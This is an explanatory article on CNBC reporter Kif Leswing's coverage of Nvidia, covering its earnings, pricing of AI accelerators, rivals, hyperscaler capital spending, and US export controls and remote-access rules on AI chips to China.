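# Kif Leswing's CNBC reporting on Nvidia, AI chips and export controls

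## Who Kif Leswing is and how he reports on AI chips

Kif Leswing is a technology reporter at CNBC, the US business news channel and website. He joined in 2019 to cover Apple and the wider hardware industry, and over the following years he wrote more and more about AI chips, especially those of Nvidia, the largest seller. He writes mainly for people who follow companies and their shares, so his stories typically start from quarterly results, a product launch, a deal or an executive's departure. This reporting is also useful to people outside the stock market because public companies have to disclose a good deal about what they sell and spend. Much of what outsiders can learn about who is buying computing power for AI, and at what price, first appears in these disclosures.

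### Accelerators, compute and hyperscalers

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the calculations of AI models quickly. Training a language model and getting an answer from it both consist mostly of multiplying and adding the very large collection of numbers that makes up the model. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because the design comes from video games, where drawing an image also means doing the same small calculation for many points at once. Some very large customers commission accelerators for their own use, often with a partner such as the chip company Broadcom. These are usually called custom AI chips.

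Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models, often measured in operations per second. Nvidia's *CES 2025 Highlights* (2025), a slide deck about the company's announcements at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, gives figures for two machines at opposite ends of the range. A desktop computer for AI developers can perform one petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations a second. A system that joins 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can perform 1.4 exaflops, 1,400 times as much. Both figures count operations on four-bit numbers, which are very coarse. Chips perform fewer operations a second on more precise numbers, so the two figures can be fairly compared with each other but not with older chips' original ratings.

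Hyperscalers, which are companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centers, buy these systems by the thousand. They use some of the compute themselves, and several rent out the rest. Their orders are why a hardware reporter now spends so much time on Nvidia, which most people knew for gaming cards ten years ago.

### From gadgets to data centers

Jeffrey McCracken, CNBC.com's managing editor, announced Leswing's arrival in a note to the newsroom on March 4, 2019, which Roush (2019) published the same day in *CNBC.com hires Leswing to cover Apple*. According to McCracken, Leswing came from northern Virginia, graduated from Oberlin College, and got his start as an intern covering gadgets at Gizmodo and its parent company, Gawker Media. He had spent the previous three years at Business Insider, writing about Apple, the headset maker Magic Leap and other technology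 companies. He was to start at CNBC's headquarters in Englewood Cliffs, New Jersey, and move to San Francisco later that year.

The note gives no years for Oberlin or Gizmodo. *Kif Leswing*, a profile on Qwoted, a site that connects reporters with expert sources, adds that his degree is in economics and that he also wrote for Wired. It lists seven years of covering the technology industry, and its newest listed story dates from June 2020, so he probably began around 2013.

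McCracken also left out Fortune, where the dates are firmer. Fortune was publishing Leswing's work by November 18, 2015, and its list of his articles, Fortune's *Kif Leswing*, ends on January 7, 2016. A move to Business Insider early in 2016 fits the three years in the CNBC note. His subjects at Fortune included mobile carriers, Snapchat's advertising, airport Wi-Fi and a version of Windows that Microsoft had customized for China. One undated Fortune headline is about the carrier Sprint's plan to cut labor costs as its earnings missed estimates, so he was covering company results well before he wrote about Nvidia's.

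Leswing's early work at CNBC focused heavily on Apple. The stories in his Qwoted profile are about iPhone sales, Apple's maps, and the company's refusal to forecast its next quarter during the pandemic. He was already writing about chips by June 2020, when the headline of his story on Apple's developer conference included the company's decision to drop Intel's processors. His stories about AI chips came later, and include headlines on Nvidia's weak quarter in August 2022, its A100 chip in February 2023, export compliance in April 2025 and a Qualcomm data-center chip in June 2026.

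By late 2025, Leswing's coverage had expanded well beyond Apple. Prowly's *Kif Leswing*, an entry in a contact database for publicists, lists eleven CNBC headlines from that period. Four concern Apple executives arriving or leaving. Six concern the AI hardware business, with three on Nvidia and one each on the memory maker Micron, the chip designer Marvell and the server maker Dell. The last is about OpenAI's plans for its own device. The database still lists his subjects as computers and technology, and "Apple Products". The sample is small and comes from a few busy weeks that included Nvidia's results, so the proportions would look different in, say, the month of an iPhone launch.

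Leswing, a reporter, has made no known public statement of his own views on AI risk. The closest his work comes to the subject is a CNBC story of March 20, 2023, headlined "In San Francisco, some people wonder when AI will kill us all". Niche Museums' *Misalignment Museum* (2023) lists it among the press coverage of a San Francisco exhibition whose premise is that rogue AI has destroyed most of humanity and would like to apologize to the rest. "Misalignment" is the field's word for an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The headline attributes the worry to "some people" and doesn't show whether Leswing shares it.

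### How a company-news story comes together

A company-news story starts with a trigger, usually an event with a specific date and often a specific time. Quarterly results are the most regular trigger, because companies announce the date in advance and reporters can write the background before the numbers are released. Other triggers include product launches, government actions such as new export rules, and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. The reporter next compares the news with what investors had expected, then adds the company's side from its written statement, its reply to the reporter's questions or its executives' call with analysts. The share price comes last, which for results mostly means trading after the New York market closes. The headline on one of Leswing's January 2020 stories, listed by Qwoted as "Apple rises as earnings and iPhone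 sales smash expectations", includes the trigger, the comparison with expectations and the share price move.

"Expectations" here generally means the consensus estimate, which is the average of the forecasts that analysts at banks and brokerages publish for a company's revenue and earnings per share. A result above the consensus is called a beat, and one below it is called a miss. The company usually issues its own forecast for the next quarter, called guidance, and analysts rely on it heavily when making theirs.

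Nvidia's bad summer of 2022 is a useful case because several newsrooms covered it and disagreed about how bad it was. The quarter ended on July 31, 2022, but it belongs to Nvidia's fiscal 2023 because the company's financial years start about eleven months before the matching calendar years. On August 8, before the full accounts were ready, Nvidia warned that revenue would be about $6.70 billion, 17% below the $8.10 billion it had forecast in May. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces Preliminary Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2023* (2022) reprinted the warning.

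That was the trigger for the story. Within three paragraphs, Bloomberg News' *Nvidia Cuts Quarterly Revenue Forecast on Gaming Slump* also gave the earlier outlook for comparison, reported a fall of about 5% in the shares, and included a comment from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang explained that projected "sell-through" of gaming products, meaning sales to the final customer, had dropped as the quarter went on. When sell-through slows, distributors and computer makers are left with unsold stock and order less from Nvidia.

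Nvidia's full results followed on August 24, but news outlets gave different figures for earnings and forecasts. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s stock falls as lower gaming sales drag on revenue and guidance* (2022) reported earnings of 51 cents a share against the $1.26 that analysts had forecast, and called the results far below expectations. GamesBeat reported revenue of $6.7 billion, as expected, and earnings of 26 cents a share against an expected 35.

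Both outlets were describing the same quarter. Part of the gap comes from accounting, since SiliconANGLE used earnings before certain costs, such as paying staff in shares, while GamesBeat used the figure under standard accounting rules. Most of it is probably due to timing. Analysts cut their forecasts after the August 8 warning, and $1.26 looks like an average from before it. As a result, one story described a collapse, while the other said revenue had matched what everyone expected by then. A reported "beat" or "miss" means little unless the reader knows which estimate the reporter used and when the analysts made it.

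### What it catches and what slips past

The method's main strength is speed. Readers of the business press knew about the drop in demand for gaming chips on August 8, sixteen days before Nvidia published its accounts. Suppliers and customers can give even earlier signals. Prowly's list includes a Leswing headline about Micron ending its sales of memory to consumers as AI demand climbed. Outsiders can learn of a shortage from a decision like that before it appears in official statistics. The numbers are also more trustworthy than most numbers about AI, since a company that misstates its revenue to shareholders can expect lawsuits and a regulatory investigation.

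Reporting quickly sacrifices some accuracy. GamesBeat's story put Nvidia's data-center revenue a year earlier at $24 billion. Nvidia reported in its statement that this revenue had grown 61% to $3.81 billion, which implies about $2.4 billion the year before, so the story was off by a factor of ten. Anyone who checks the company's release can easily catch such errors, which are otherwise easy to repeat.

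A more serious weakness is that coverage of the headline news can miss a larger change. In August 2022 the coverage was about a slump in gaming, which deserved the headline because gaming revenue had fallen 44% in three months and wrecked Nvidia's forecast. But within a year Nvidia had also become mainly a data-center company. Based on the growth rates in Nvidia's statement, gaming revenue had fallen from about $3.0 billion a year earlier to $2.04 billion, while data-center revenue had risen from about $2.4 billion to $3.81 billion.

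Nothing in the August figures pointed to the AI boom, however, so it would be unfair to say that the reporters missed it. Data-center revenue had grown only 1% over the previous quarter, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November. A careful reader could have seen from the figures that Nvidia was becoming a different kind of company. But a story that compares results with forecasts has little room for a slow change that everyone has already forecast, because such a change produces neither a beat nor a miss.

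The method also depends on what companies choose or are required to disclose. A story based on Nvidia's results can report its data center revenue, but not how many accelerators each customer received, which models they trained on them, or how many of the chips sat idle waiting for electricity. Privately held AI laboratories publish no quarterly accounts, so this kind of reporting covers their use of compute secondhand, through the suppliers and cloud companies that do publish them. A company's claim about its own products can also itself be the news. Prowly's list includes the headline "Nvidia says its GPUs are a 'generation ahead' of Google's AI chips", which accurately records Nvidia's position but is not evidence about the chips.

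Explanations of share price moves need similar care. Investors react to the past quarter's results, guidance for the next quarter and other market influences within the same few minutes, so the cause a story gives for a 3% fall is an informed guess. In August 2022 SiliconANGLE attributed the drop to the forecast for the coming quarter, which is plausible because the bad news about the quarter just ended was two weeks old.

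### When the company quotes the coverage

Nvidia has used the headline of a CNBC story by Leswing to promote one of its products. On January 6, 2025, at CES, the company announced Project DIGITS, a small desktop machine for people who develop AI models. Nvidia (2025) described it in the press release as "a personal AI supercomputer". ITPro's *The Grace Blackwell Superchip comes to millions of developers* (2025) gives the price as $3,000. A slide in Nvidia's CES deck shows Leswing's headline, "NVIDIA's tiny computer for AI developers steals the show at CES", with the machine's specifications. The slide credits CNBC but doesn't name Leswing. It also omits the machine's price, although the deck includes the $1,299 starting price of Nvidia's new gaming laptops.

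The deck contains sixteen such lines from the press, none of them critical. One quotes TechCrunch calling Project DIGITS a personal AI supercomputer. That phrase comes from Nvidia's own press release, so the company is quoting its own words and crediting them to a news outlet.

None of this counts against Leswing's story, since companies choose their quotations after publication and reporters have no say. The choice shows which sentences are useful to Nvidia. It can put praise such as "steals the show" on a slide but not a 17% revenue shortfall, so a reader who knew the press only from Nvidia's decks would think the coverage was entirely favorable.

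The practice continued in Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), the deck from the company's GTC conference, which credits three lines to CNBC. One is praise for the event from Jim Cramer, a host on the channel. The other two are claims that Nvidia has by far the lowest cost per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and that its Vera Rubin system is ten times more efficient than the one before. The deck credits these two claims only to the network, so it is unclear whether they came from a reporter, a guest or one of Nvidia's own executives.

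## Nvidia's sales, its rivals and the spending on data centers

On February 23, 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC published *Meet the $10,000 Nvidia chip powering the race for A.I.* In it, Leswing (2023) described Nvidia's A100, which much of the new AI software relied on, as "one of the most critical tools in the artificial intelligence industry". The chip was nearly three years old by then, and Nvidia had already announced its successor. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the yearly State of AI Report, recommended the story two days later and noted that it used data from his Compute Index, which tracks the size of known GPU clusters.

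The price mattered because training a large language model takes many chips. A thousand A100s at $10,000 each cost $10 million, and ten thousand cost $100 million, before servers, networking and electricity. Most universities and small companies can't spend that, so they rent compute from a cloud company or work on smaller models. Even developers with enough money can't always get the chips. When Nvidia can't make enough, a developer who ordered early can train a model months before an equally rich competitor who ordered late. Who has the chips is therefore a fair guide to who will be able to train the next large model.

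### From a $10,000 chip to a $3 million rack

The A100's successor was the H100, the main chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation. *Jensen Huang unveils new Nvidia super-chip before robots come onstage* (King, 2024) puts the price of Hopper chips at an estimated $30,000 to $40,000, with some resellers asking several times as much. *Hoppers, Blackwells, and Rubins*, Keegan's guide to Nvidia's hardware, gives a wider range of $20,000 to $40,000 for the H100. Both ranges are estimates, and large buyers negotiate their prices. In March 2024 Huang told CNBC that the next generation, Blackwell, would also cost $30,000 to $40,000 a chip.

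The H100 cost four times as much as the A100, but each calculation costs less on any task that the H100 runs more than four times as fast. Keegan credits it with a 30-fold improvement at the kind of processing that language models need, though that is a best case and most work speeds up by less.

With Blackwell, large customers began to buy whole racks. Nvidia joins two Blackwell GPUs and an ordinary processor into a "superchip", which Keegan prices at $60,000 to $70,000. The 72-GPU system described earlier contains 36 superchips and costs roughly $3 million. The superchips account for $2.2 million to $2.5 million of that, leaving at least half a million dollars for networking, liquid cooling and other parts. The whole system costs about $42,000 per GPU, slightly above the top of Huang's range for the chip alone.

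Nvidia is now shipping its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as companies with working racks. She adds that Nvidia called this the fastest production ramp in its history but gave neither the number shipped nor the average price. Without either figure, outsiders can only estimate how many chips Nvidia's revenue represents.

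### Reading the results of November 2026

Nvidia published its results for the quarter ended October 25, 2026 on November 17, five days after Huang's resignation, which the board has since reversed. Revenue, the total value of what the company sold, was $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. The yearly comparison is usually safer because seasonal swings in sales don't distort it, but the quarterly comparison shows a change of direction sooner.

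Data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, or 93% of Nvidia's total, up from 57% in the weak quarter the company reported in August 2022. Since that quarter, total revenue has grown about 17-fold and data-center revenue about 28-fold. Everything else Nvidia sells, including its gaming cards, now brings in about $8.2 billion.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%. On a $100 sale, it spent about $25 on chips, memory, assembly and other production costs. Few hardware makers have margins close to that, and Nvidia's margin explains much of what its rivals and customers are trying to do.

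Operating income, what remains after research, salaries and other running costs, is a better starting point than net income for judging how Nvidia's chip business is doing. It rose 22% from the previous quarter, while net income rose only 9%, probably because net income includes gains and losses on Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the detailed report for the quarter ended April 26, shows net income of $58.3 billion, helped by $15.9 billion of such gains before tax. In its release for the same quarter, Nvidia also gave an adjusted figure of $45.5 billion.

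Nvidia's adjusted earnings excluded stock compensation in 2022, but the company now counts it as a cost, as Blackwood notes, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported adjusted earnings of $2.68 a share for the October quarter and still described them as excluding costs such as stock compensation.

Wheatley then gives consensus estimates of $109.1 billion for revenue and $101.87 billion for data-center revenue, both of which Nvidia beat. It beat the revenue estimate by $6.7 billion, about as much as its entire revenue in the August 2022 report. This was fairly predictable, because a company that guides cautiously will beat a consensus built on its guidance. Nvidia's own guidance had been $108 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus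 3%* (2026), and the analysts had settled just above it.

The release is also only a summary of the accounts. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that Nvidia normally files its full quarterly report on the same day, but this time promised it in "the coming weeks". On December 1 the finance chief, Colette Kress, said the report was nearly complete. The Securities and Exchange Commission has begun examining Nvidia's accounting, and *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the inquiry as in its early stages. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, repeats Reuters' caution that investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing and that many close without action. Nobody has shown that any published figure is wrong, but the full report is worth checking against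 the November numbers when it appears.

### The week that flatters the forecast

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the current quarter, a forecast that includes no sales of data-center compute to China. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion. Nvidia's revenue for all of fiscal 2025 was $130.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

The forecast is 12% above the quarter just ended, which looks like healthy growth. But the new quarter is a week longer. Nvidia's year ends on the last Sunday in January, and every few years the calendar forces it to add a week. Its Form 10-Q for the April quarter states that fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and that its fourth quarter has 14 instead of the usual 13. Dividing by weeks gives a fairer comparison:

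| Quarter | Revenue | Weeks | Revenue per week | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | 13 | $8.9 billion | |
| Guidance, low end | $126.1 billion | 14 | $9.0 billion | +1% |
| Guidance, midpoint | $130.0 billion | 14 | $9.3 billion | +4% |
| Guidance, high end | $133.9 billion | 14 | $9.6 billion | +7% |

The midpoint implies that average weekly sales will grow about 4% from the previous quarter, well below that quarter's 20% growth. The extra week also inflates the yearly comparison. $130 billion is 91% more than the $68.1 billion of the same quarter a year earlier, but the increase per week is 77%.

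Dividing sales by the number of weeks removes about two-thirds of the growth in the headline figure, a calculation readers can do from one line of an official filing. It is only an approximation, because shipments are uneven, and it does not show that Nvidia's growth is about to stall. Sales in the October quarter were 7% above the company's guidance, and if Nvidia beat its guidance by that much again, weekly sales would rise by about 12%.

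### How rivals compete

AMD and Intel compete with Nvidia most directly. They sell general accelerators, which any customer can buy and use for many kinds of model. Their difficulty is partly that developers have spent well over a decade writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that work to another company's chip takes time and tends to cause problems. A rival therefore has to offer a lower price or better performance, usually by enough to justify the move.

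Custom AI chips avoid some of this difficulty because the customer controls both the chip and the software. Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, are the oldest large example, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have their own chips. The customer decides what the chip should do, and a partner such as Broadcom turns that into a design a factory can produce, supplies some of the circuitry, and manages the manufacturing.

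Nvidia's gross margin is the main reason for hyperscalers to design their own chips. If $75 of every $100 paid to Nvidia is above the cost of production, a hyperscaler that buys billions of dollars of accelerators can afford a large design team and a fee to Broadcom and still save money. A small company can't, because the design costs are about the same whether it needs a thousand chips or a million. A custom chip is also riskier, because it may suit the AI models in use when engineers design it but do badly on later ones.

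Leswing reported in December 2025 that Broadcom expected its quarterly AI chip sales to double to $8.2 billion. Over nearly the same three months, Nvidia had data-center revenue of $62.3 billion, more than seven times as much. The gap in compute was probably smaller than the gap in dollars, since Nvidia's figure includes complete systems and a very high margin. Qualcomm, which built its business on phone chips, has been trying to enter the same market. Leswing covered its data-center chip in June 2026.

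Market-share figures may not reflect this competition. Keegan cites estimates that Nvidia has as much as 98% of the market for data-center GPUs, but a TPU isn't a GPU, so Google could replace every Nvidia chip it owns without reducing that share. Google has also started selling its chips to others. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of capital spending, quotes Google telling investors in October 2026 that its free cash flow had suffered partly because it was paying for inventory "to support TPU system sales". Google therefore competes for Nvidia's other customers while installing Vera Rubin racks itself.

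If these rivals were forcing Nvidia to cut prices, its gross margin would likely be among the first figures to show it. Nvidia expects that margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. But Nvidia still can't meet demand, so costlier memory and more complex racks, both of which Blackwood mentions, seem a likelier cause than price cuts. Those costs would be a less convincing explanation if the margin kept falling for several more quarters.

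### How capital spending becomes Nvidia's revenue

Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscalers' capital spending. A hyperscaler sets its budget for the year, finds land and electricity, and orders systems many months ahead. Nvidia then commits to buying chips and memory from its own suppliers, and it records revenue when the finished systems reach the customer. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. The new total equals more than three years of production costs at that quarter's rate of about $29 billion, so Nvidia is betting heavily that orders will keep growing.

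Nvidia records the revenue from a sale faster than the buyer records the cost. If Google buys a rack for $3 million, Nvidia records the revenue at once. Google treats the rack as an asset and spreads the cost over its useful life, which it generally puts at six years for servers, so its profit falls by only $125,000 a quarter. But Google pays the cash early. Investors therefore watch free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, because it can fall sharply while profit still looks strong.

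Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Not all of that money went to chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and Google put about 35% of its technical spending into data centers rather than servers and networking. Nvidia's revenue from the customers it classes as hyperscale was $60.1 billion in its October quarter. Even if all of that revenue came from these four companies, it would equal less than 29% of their capital spending.

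The remaining $47.5 billion of data-center revenue came from customers that Nvidia groups as AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. Revenue from this group almost tripled in a year, while hyperscale revenue grew by about 70%, so the hyperscalers' share of data-center revenue fell from roughly 69% to 56%. Two years earlier, King had described Nvidia as highly dependent on a handful of cloud companies and said its main challenge was finding more customers. Nvidia has since found more, though many are younger companies that rely more on borrowed money.

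### Can the spending last?

In February 2026 Huang said that the spending was sustainable. He has an interest in saying so, since Nvidia may lose sales if its customers cut back. His opinion has some value because he sees orders that nobody outside the company can see, but his claim needs other evidence. He made the argument more fully in August, when Nvidia quoted him as saying that AI's output was now profitable and that "compute is revenue". In other words, a cloud company with more accelerators can sell more AI services, and the spending pays for itself.

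The best support for this comes from Amazon, whose management expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and told investors in October, "We can fund this plan." Supply also seems to be a tighter limit than demand. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Kress said on December 1 that demand still exceeded Nvidia's supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). The four companies together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and their early comments on 2027 all point to higher spending. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies, including these four, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion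 in 2027.

But plans to spend are weak evidence that the spending will pay off. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Fitzgerald thinks their capital spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. The increase of about $270 billion would be more than four times their remaining free cash flow, so they would need much higher earnings from AI or a great deal of debt. Some of those earnings are still only hoped for, including any from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Meta told investors that Muse is very expensive to run, and that the company expects to cut the cost more than tenfold within a year, which would let Muse become profitable once its revenue has grown.

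Nvidia also finances some of the demand for its own products. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a section of its annual report for fiscal 2026, discloses that it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds that year, including AI developers that buy its products directly or through cloud companies. It also guaranteed $3.5 billion of partners' obligations for land, power and buildings. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, it bought another $18.6 billion of private holdings. That equals 23% of the quarter's revenue, which is an upper limit on the share that Nvidia funded itself, since much of the money will go to salaries or other suppliers. The sums are too small to explain Nvidia's growth, but they make its revenue more fragile, because a fall in AI investment would reduce both the value of its holdings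 and the orders from those companies.

Investors have become more nervous. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, connects November's fall in technology shares with doubts about whether the money and debt behind the AI buildout will pay off. Nvidia's shares closed 14% lower on November 20, three days after the company beat every forecast. But the accounting inquiry and the trouble over Huang came in the same month, so the share price is poor evidence about data centers in particular.

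Much of the disagreement arises because "sustainable" can refer to the level of spending or to its growth. The hyperscalers could probably keep spending at the 2026 level for years, because their other businesses earn so much. Sustaining the recent pace of growth would be harder, and Nvidia needs growth. Kress forecasts that revenue will rise by about 75% in fiscal 2028. If the current quarter meets its guidance, fiscal 2028 revenue would be roughly $740 billion, as much as the four hyperscalers together expect to spend in 2026 on chips, buildings and everything else. If they repeated that spending in 2027, their cash flow would probably recover, but Nvidia would almost certainly miss its forecast.

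## US export controls on AI chips to China

Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-center compute to China, a result of both US and Chinese policy. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI accelerators to China since October 2022, to limit the compute available to the Chinese military and Chinese AI developers. More recently, the Chinese government has held back purchases of chips that the US allows, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

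The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls, mostly through license requirements. If a chip exceeds set technical limits, the seller must get an export license before shipping it to a restricted country. Officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, so the requirement works as a ban, while under case-by-case review an application has a real chance of approval. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators, but the US rules apply to them because their production relies on American technology.

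### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second was 600 gigabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters in training, where thousands of chips share the work and constantly pass results to one another.

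Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, reduced the speed of its chip-to-chip links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold this version in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, creating the H800. Both chips were still very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. It also added a test of performance per square millimeter, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about half the limit. But the rule no longer restricted link speed and had never restricted memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and faster memory than the H100's.

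| Chip | Processing score | Link speed | Memory speed | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | License required from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | License required from 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | License required from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | License required from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | License required from April 2025 |
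| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

Fast memory is especially valuable for inference, or answering users, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory for every token it generates. Nellis and Freifeld explained in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the H20 was slow at training, but its memory made it competitive with some of Nvidia's unrestricted chips at inference. Inference was also quickly becoming the largest part of the market.

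### The H20 notice of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export its H20 chip to China. On April 14, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The same day, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States over four years. Nvidia disclosed the restriction on April 15 and warned of a $5.5 billion charge for unsold H20s, commitments to buy parts, and related costs. Its shares fell about 6% in after-hours trading.

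The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the two properties Nvidia had been free to keep high. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers could use the chips in a supercomputer, a use the US had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had already done this by equipping a training site for a large model with H20s, which very likely broke the existing rules. This was the think tank's inference, and no court has ruled on it.

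On April 16 a House committee that investigates competition with China opened an inquiry into Nvidia's sales in Asia and how its chips might have reached DeepSeek. Leswing's CNBC story that day reported Nvidia's reply that it follows the government's directions "to the letter". This was a fair description of Nvidia's conduct with the H20, which it designed to meet the published limits and sold until the government changed them. But the committee was also asking where chips went after Nvidia sold them, which Nvidia might not know even if it obeyed every rule.

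Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge on May 28. The charge was $1 billion less than Nvidia had warned because it could reuse some of the materials. The total cost was higher because Nvidia had also been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

### Washington allows sales, Beijing holds them back

The halt in Nvidia's H20 shipments to China lasted three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume them. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Little revenue followed, because Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

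In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing score and faster memory, yet the US had restricted the H20 eight months earlier as a supercomputer risk. Diplomacy explains this change better than any new judgment about the hardware. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the decision followed a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang.

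The bureau put the policy into its rules in January 2026, when it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. This group includes the H200 but not Blackwell. The chips also had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff before they went on to China. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

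Even with permission, Nvidia sold few H200s to China. On February 24, 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had sold none there so far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Reluctance among the bureau's leaders is an unlikely cause, because three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

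China limited H200 imports more tightly than the United States limited exports. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August under its own case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In the quarter ended October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China, about 2% of its data-center revenue. Kress said on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why.

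AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Even at $20,000 a chip, the bottom of the estimated range for the older H100, $2.4 billion in revenue would account for only 120,000 chips, and sales in the previous quarter were smaller. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the stored chips as sales by October 25, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

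### Closing the rental route

Despite controls on shipments, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an accelerator for a data center in China could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. In November 2026 the US government moved to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule, although the bureau enforces it.

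The rule has been in force since November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau defines "significant" with the same processing score it uses for single chips, added up across the data center. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The total includes data centers that share work over a network, so operators can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading the chips among several sites.

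The bureau also introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The same rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, so details could change.

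Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips after sale and letting Congress review licenses for China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

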